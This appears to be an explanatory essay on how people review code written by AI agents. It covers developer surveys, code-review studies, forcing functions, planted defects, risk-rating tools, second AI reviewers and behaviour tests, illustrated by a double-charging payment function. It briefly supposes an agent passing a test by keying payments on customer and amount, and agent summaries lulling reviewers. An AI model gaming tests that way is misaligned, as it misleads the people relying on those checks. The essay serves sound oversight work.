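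News coverage of the same survey connected AI with unhappiness at work. According to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), 22% of developers were happy in their jobs, about a third were unhappy and nearly half were "complacent" (a measure of job satisfaction, unrelated to automation complacency). Burnout or fatigue was the most common reason for complacency, but only 21% of the complacent group gave it, or roughly a tenth of everyone who answered.

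These figures don't show that AI caused the fatigue. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) lists several other pressures on developers, including unclear priorities and a weak job market. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports a rise in its headline but gives no earlier burnout figure for comparison.

Comparing Stack Overflow's surveys across years is also risky. Our World in Data notes that in 2026 Stack Overflow changed its question about AI from use in the "development process" to use in the respondent's "role at work", and added agents to the wording. The 2025 survey covered checking code in more detail. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 66% of the 2025 respondents had a problem with AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% found debugging AI-generated code more time-consuming.

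Programmers who complained in 2025 about almost-right answers were mostly describing older tools and a different way of working, before agents became common. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to a smaller survey in April 2026 used agents at work every day, compared with 14% in 2025.

In the JetBrains survey, 58% of developers said they needed more time to review AI output, but 48% of regular AI users reported less mental effort. These results are compatible because AI also saves people the effort of writing routine code. The survey also found that 46% felt less ownership of their code, which may matter when somebody has to take responsibility for a failure.

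Opinion was also divided in State of Devs 2026, a survey of 5,463 developers described in *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »* (2026). Of those who gave an opinion on AI, about 50% were positive and 39% negative (calculated from the published counts). About 46% disagreed that AI had been good for their mental state, though some of them may have felt that it made no difference.

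In that survey, 62% of respondents had experienced burnout at some point in their careers, the same as the year before. This is weak evidence against a sudden crisis, because a figure covering whole careers would change slowly even if burnout had risen sharply in the past year.

BCG's survey addresses fatigue more directly, but its average includes workers in other occupations and so can't show whether reviewing code is especially tiring.

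### What programmers can report about themselves

Programmers are the best source on whether they enjoy their work. They can also describe how they check code, but they may make their habits sound more careful than they are, particularly to an interviewer from their own company. A developer who admits to skimming is therefore easier to believe than one who claims to read every line.

Programmers can't report how many defects they miss, because they don't know about them. In the silent-defect experiment, people were usually confident about code that didn't work, and a survey would have recorded that confidence as a positive result. Programmers also can't reliably report how well they understand their agent's code.

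Reports of speed and effort are only slightly more reliable. Developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and students who used Gemini reacted more slowly without rating their workload any higher. The 45.2% who said debugging AI-generated code was slower were also comparing from memory. They may well be right, but the survey can't confirm it.

Reports of exhaustion are more useful, because exhaustion matters even when the person is reviewing well. People who dread a task may rush it, avoid it or leave the job. If a team ignores these complaints until it has proof of missed defects, its best reviewers could be the first to leave.

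### Why some people enjoy it and others don't

Two programmers quoted by Entrepreneur differ on whether AI has made their work more fulfilling. Marc Backes, a senior software engineer at Directus, used to enjoy building features and solving technical problems. He now delegates much of this to AI agents and finds the work "definitely less fulfilling". Simon Willison, who founded the open-source project Datasette, finds his work "a lot more fulfilling" because he can finish projects alone that would once have needed a small team.

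Their accounts suggest that how programmers feel about agents depends partly on what they liked about programming. Backes misses solving the problems himself, while Willison enjoys having more finished projects. Agents leave programmers less of the problem-solving but help them finish more projects. If a survey asked whether AI had made work better or worse, the two men would give opposite answers, even if agents had changed their working days in the same way.

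Experience only partly explains programmers' differing views of AI coding. In the JetBrains survey, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. But the programmer with 46 years of experience loved vibe coding, and neither Backes nor Willison is a beginner.

Having a choice about using AI tools probably helps. Willison is his own manager, while some of the people complaining about slop said that their companies had pushed AI tools on them. But Backes feels pressure from the whole industry and worries that he will fall behind, even though his manager isn't pressing him to use AI. Even Willison finds it exhausting to keep up with new AI tools. In the Harness survey, 46% of respondents were struggling with pressure to work faster than they could sustain. Control over the pace of work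 may therefore matter more than the choice of tools.

How programmers feel about working with AI-written code also depends on the stakes. Vibe coders mostly described weekend projects, prototypes and small tools for their own use, and many warned against the practice for anything that handles passwords or sensitive data. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo. The same person could enjoy vibe coding a demo and still hate reviewing code for a payment system.

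The difference between the enthusiastic and exhausted accounts is most likely whether people read the code. The most enthusiastic accounts come from people who mostly don't, and several of the most exhausted come from people who read it all day. If so, the two groups aren't really disagreeing about reviewing, because one of them does very little of it. Programmers whose company buys agents after hearing how enjoyable they are, but requires every line to be checked, probably won't enjoy them as much.

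This explanation is hard to separate from the effect of the stakes, since people read more carefully when mistakes would be serious, and such work is stressful anyway. Another large survey wouldn't separate the two. A more useful study would follow a few dozen programmers for a month and ask them after each session how they felt, how serious an error would have been and who had set the deadline. Their editors could record whether they had opened the diff. Comparing each person's low-stakes sessions with and without reading the code would show whether the reading itself wears people out.

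## Tests of ways to help the reviewer

Few remedies for poor reviewing have been tested by counting the defects reviewers catch with and without them. Making people think before they accept an AI's answer has good experimental support, but the evidence comes from a task about meals rather than code review. The usual limits on the size and length of reviews come from a tool vendor's study of one customer. JetBrains's new framework is still a design, and no published test has yet used it to review code. The most radical proposal is to stop reading most code and check its behaviour instead. This can work well, but only for the kinds of failure that somebody thinks to check for.

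### Smaller changes and shorter sessions

Many guides tell reviewers to read at most 400 lines at a time, to go no faster than 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. These numbers come from a study of code reviews for Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software that finished in 2006. Smart Bear, which ran the study, also sold the review tool Cisco was using. According to Smart Bear's summary on CMCrossroads, 50 developers did 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code over ten months.

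Smart Bear judged reviews by defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines. Density was much lower for changes above 200 lines and for reviewers who read quickly. But Smart Bear didn't assign changes of different sizes at random, and nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Jason Cohen, Smart Bear's founder, told Dr. Dobb's that reviewers take extra care over risky code and point out every little thing. If programmers keep risky changes small, small changes will have a high defect density even if size doesn't affect attention.

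Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, quotes the original chapter at length, and some of its findings are hard to reconcile. Reading speed had no clear relation to the size of the change, and the number of defects found per hour was roughly constant. But

defects found per line = defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour

so if neither figure on the right changes with size, the density can't either. Part of the drop may come from dividing by small numbers. A single comment on a 20-line change counts as 50 defects per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change needs 50 comments to reach the same density. In the 300 reviews that Smart Bear examined closely, 61% found no defects at all.

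The same formula makes fast readers look worse whenever the hourly rate is constant. Fast reading may really cause reviewers to miss defects, but finding defects also slows reviewers down, because they have to stop and write about each one.

The argument for the time limit is the weakest. Smart Bear's summary divides 400 lines by 400 lines an hour to get one hour. It also says that concentration generally fades after 60 to 90 minutes, and the original chapter says that detection rates plummet after that. The specialists who read mammograms in England showed no such fall in detection over 200 cases, though reviewing code may be more tiring.

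Later accounts claim more than the study does. Bitpipe's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review* credits Cisco with a "70-90% yield" for reviewers who keep within the limits. A yield is the share of existing defects that reviewers find, but the summary counts only the defects they found.

The evidence for keeping changes small is much better than the evidence for a strict 400-line limit. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a 2019 study by Baum and colleagues, which found that reviewers were more effective on smaller changes. It also cites Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites research in which reviewers paid less attention to the later parts of a change. It is therefore sensible to ask an agent for small changes, with the riskiest file first.

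At 400 lines an hour, a 3,000-line diff takes seven and a half hours to read. Splitting the diff into eight parts doesn't reduce the total time, and it can separate two pieces of code that are only wrong in combination.

In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, the author had added notes for the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these cases. Smart Bear concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while explaining the code. Conley suspected that the notes had made reviewers less critical. An agent's summary could easily make reviewers less critical without helping the agent catch its mistakes, since the agent can describe its code without checking it again.

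### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts people when they are about to decide, so they have to reason instead of following a habit. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of which were wrong.

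| What participants had to do | A possible equivalent in code review |
|---|---|
| Choose an answer, then see the AI's suggestion and decide whether to change it | List the ways a change could fail before opening the diff |
| Press a button to see the suggestion | Keep the agent's summary hidden until the reviewer asks for it |
| Wait 30 seconds for the suggestion | Delay the approve button |

Compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, the forcing designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others. A team might therefore get the least improvement from the reviewers who most dislike checking.

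Choosing a replacement for a potato takes seconds, but a programmer who wrote a rival version of every function would lose the time the agent had saved. Listing possible failures instead takes less time, and it addresses the step that participants in the silent-defect experiment found hardest, working out what to test. A reviewer who writes down "the network loses the reply" has nearly found the double charge in the payment function, whereas a 30-second delay wouldn't prompt anyone to think of the lost reply.

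The list is an untested suggestion, because the experiment involved neither lists nor code. Reviewers who had to write a list for every change would probably start writing "none". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much disruption can add mental load and make people perform worse. It makes more sense to require the list only for changes that could do serious harm.

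### Planting mistakes to measure attention

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students from an introductory Java course an hour to solve one problem with a completion tool that suggested single lines of code. To see who was paying attention, they had the tool occasionally suggest a wrong line, such as subtracting one from a counter that should go up, and had not warned the students beforehand.

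Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more of these attention checks, with a strong correlation of 0.73. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a student who accepts everything must also accept the planted mistakes. Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail slightly fewer checks (−0.26) but also to pass slightly fewer of the program's tests (−0.17). The paper's discussion says that students who looked longer performed better, which contradicts its own figure for tests passed.

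Failing the checks was only weakly related to solving the problem (also −0.17). A student can accept a bad line and repair it a minute later, so a failed check doesn't necessarily mean a defect in the finished program.

The experiment used planted mistakes to measure attention and didn't test whether they improve it. Hutchison and colleagues suggest using them to give students feedback. In code review, planted defects could help with two problems found in research on monitoring: real defects are rare, and reviewers seldom learn what they missed. If 20 of 1,000 changes are defective, planting defects in another 100 of them raises the share of defective changes from 2% to 12%. Reviewers should then object more readily, so they would catch more real defects but also raise more false alarms.

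The planted defects would have to resemble the ones that matter, since practice at spotting a reversed counter won't help reviewers much with spotting lost replies. The tool would also have to remove every planted defect before release.

### A map that changes with the program

Chou and colleagues designed the Vibe-GUIDE interface to keep a programmer's mental model up to date while an agent changes the code. It shows a diagram beside the chat, meant to have no more than eight modules. Each stands for something the program does, and arrows show how the modules work together. A module blinks while the agent is working on it and stays highlighted after a change.

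Sixteen programmers used the same agent for three tasks, each building on the one before, in a library that converts marked-up text into web pages. Eight had the diagram and eight had only the chat. All 48 attempts passed their tests within the 15-minute limit. The programmers then answered questions about the features they had just added. The median score was 6 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without it. They could look through the project while answering, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the low scores.

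The diagram may have changed what people understood. Each group earned 44 points on those questions, but the diagram group got 37 of them for explaining how parts of the program relate, compared with 27 for the chat-only group. The chat-only group did better at saying exactly where code was. Chou and colleagues argue that understanding relationships matters more, because a programmer can search for a forgotten location. With eight people per group, the difference could be due to chance.

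The clearest difference was in pace. The later tasks took the chat-only group a median of 4.5 minutes longer than the first, compared with 0.4 minutes longer for the diagram group. This suggests that the diagram saved people from working out the program again for each task. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and had made many others, so the result needs to be replicated. A Claude model marked the comprehension answers, and no human checked its marking.

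People with the diagram reported slightly more mental demand and trusted the agent a little less. All eight participants said they accepted at least some changes without really checking them. The diagram shows where a change happened but not why, and it could contain mistakes because a model generates it. Vibe-GUIDE is a promising aid to understanding, but it is untested as an aid to review because the experiment didn't ask anyone to find a defect.

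### Directing attention by risk

JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that reviewers need to know which parts of a change to distrust. A model presents easy and difficult code with the same apparent confidence, so a cautious reviewer has to read everything, which becomes impractical as changes grow. JetBrains proposes that reviewers instead match their effort to the risk of each part, which it calls trust calibration. Reviewers would start with an overview of the change, then move to individual files and then to short passages, guided by risk ratings for files and lines.

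The framework is based on *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), a design study by JetBrains and Lund University. The researchers asked 17 practitioners what made reviewing AI-written code difficult, and seven of them helped to sketch a tool. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous" problems. Broken code came up most often, but the researchers set it aside as a problem to solve during code generation rather than review. Their conclusion that trust is the central problem partly reflects that choice.

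The researchers then showed survey respondents an animated walk-through of the tool. They received 97 responses and discarded 54 that appeared to come from language models. Of the remaining 43 people, 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall reviewing effort, and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of deciding what to trust. About a third had attended one of the earlier workshops, so those respondents were partly judging their own ideas. Nobody reviewed code with the tool, and less effort would be a bad result if it came from reviewers trusting the wrong lines.

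The framework depends on accurate risk ratings, which are hard to produce. Chou and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers made faster, better-targeted edits when the code likely to need editing was highlighted. Highlighting code to which the model had assigned a low probability did not help. A retry loop is very ordinary code, so a rating based on the model's confidence could easily mark the payment function as safe.

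Past reviews are an imperfect guide too. *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction* (2018) points out that reviewers can leave no comment on code that contains a defect, so a tool that learns from their comments may miss the same kinds of defects they do. A simple rule that treats any code that moves money as high-risk would do better on the payment function than either method.

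### A second AI reviewer

An AI reviewer is most useful when it catches the defects that the first model makes and the human reviewer misses. Suppose the human misses 60% of silent defects and the AI misses 40%. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one tells us nothing about whether the other will miss the same defect, both will miss 24%. If their misses overlap, more defects get through:

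| Assumption | Defects missed by both, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Independent misses | 24 |
| Misses with a correlation of 0.5 | 36 |
| The human misses everything the AI misses | 40 |
| Independent misses, but the human relaxes and misses 80% | 32 |

These figures are invented. In every row the pair does better than the human alone, but the gain can be much smaller than two separate success rates suggest.

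Two models are likely to make the same errors if they learned from similar code, or if both get a request that leaves out the same requirement. Using another company's model as the reviewer may remove mistakes peculiar to one model, but it won't supply the missing requirement. A reviewing model is also less independent if it starts from the first model's explanation of why the code is correct. It will do better if it has information the first model lacked, such as the payment service's documentation, or if it can run the code while the network fails.

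Other automated tools work differently from language models, so their errors should overlap less with a language model's errors. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports mixed results for automated analysis but a significant improvement from formal verification. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check code against a specification, but neither method can check a requirement that nobody has stated.

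How people respond to an AI's comments matters as much as the comments. He and colleagues analysed company records, which don't show whether people who approved changes without comment had read the automated reviews or had stopped looking. The meal experiment suggests showing the AI's comments only after reviewers have written down their own concerns. This would take longer, and some reviewers would hate it, but it would keep the AI's opinion from replacing their own.

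### The case for reading less

Programmers rarely read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs. They test the program and investigate when something goes wrong. One proposal is to treat an agent's code similarly. People would specify what the program must do, test that it does it, monitor it in operation, and read the code only where failure would have serious consequences.

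Reading code is a poor way to catch many defects, as the comments at Microsoft and the empty reviews at Cisco suggest. It also has to be repeated whenever the code changes. If an agent rewrites a function ten times, a reviewer has to read ten versions, while one good test can check them all. As models improve, an hour of reading may do less good than an hour of writing tests.

One weakness of the comparison with compilers is that a programming language has rules that determine what a program should do, whereas a request in English leaves many decisions to the agent. Tests check only the decisions that somebody thought to test. *Towards Automating Code Review Activities* (2021) cites three studies that found reviewed code less likely to introduce bugs. However, teams may review their code for reasons that also make it better, so the studies don't prove that reading every line is worthwhile.

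Deciding what to skip is a judgement about risk. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* lists several ways people judge their own understanding, including by how easy something feels to process. A reviewer might therefore skip a payment function because it feels easy, even though a failure there could do harm. Teams would do better to choose what to read by how much harm a failure could cause, and to choose before anyone sees the code.

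The other objection is that a person who has read none of the code may be unable to step in. In many emergencies they won't need to understand it, because they can switch off the new feature or restore the previous version. This fails when the old version can't handle the new data, or when the damage has already spread. The low comprehension scores in the Vibe-GUIDE experiment show that people may know little about a program that passes every test.

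### The payment function under both approaches

A careful reviewer notices that the payment function can charge the customer twice and asks for an idempotency key, created once before the loop. That prevents repeated charges within one call. But if the network loses all three replies, the customer sees "payment failed" and presses the button again. The function then runs with a new key and charges the customer a second time. The button isn't in the diff, so even a careful reviewer could miss this.

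Someone testing behaviour starts with a rule instead: each order leads to at most one charge. The test uses a stand-in for the payment service that takes the money, recognises repeated keys and loses the first three replies:

```python
def test_one_order_one_charge():
    service = FakePaymentService(lose_replies=3)
    try:
        pay_for_order(service, order)
    except PaymentFailed:
        pay_for_order(service, order)  # the customer tries again
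    assert service.number_of_charges(order) == 1
```

| Version of the code | Charges in this test |
|---|---|
| Original, with no key | 4 |
| New key on every pass through the loop | 4 |
| One key per call, created before the loop | 2 |
| One key per order, saved and reused | 1 |

The test finds a problem that a reviewer could miss when reading the function, and it will also check every later version. But it works because its author considered lost replies and an impatient customer, which the author of the function's original test did not.

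A second test should check that two orders from the same customer for the same amount lead to two charges. Otherwise, an agent could pass the first test by building the key from the customer and the amount, and the payment service would then treat the two orders as one. Chou and colleagues use a similar bug in a made-up scenario, where an expense tracker merges separate payments of the same amount on the same day.

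Monitoring the function in use gives another chance to catch the error. Suppose a shop takes 100,000 payments a day and sends 1% of them through the new function, while a program compares charges with orders. If the network loses one reply in 1,000, about one customer a day will pay twice, and the shop has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case within three days. It can then refund the customer and withdraw the function. If the network loses only one reply in 100,000, the trial would need about 300 days for the same chance, so monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when failures are rare.

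The function moves money, so somebody should read it even under the second approach. That reader needs to know where the key comes from and how long it lasts, so they can tell whether a tidier version that an agent later proposes will charge somebody twice.
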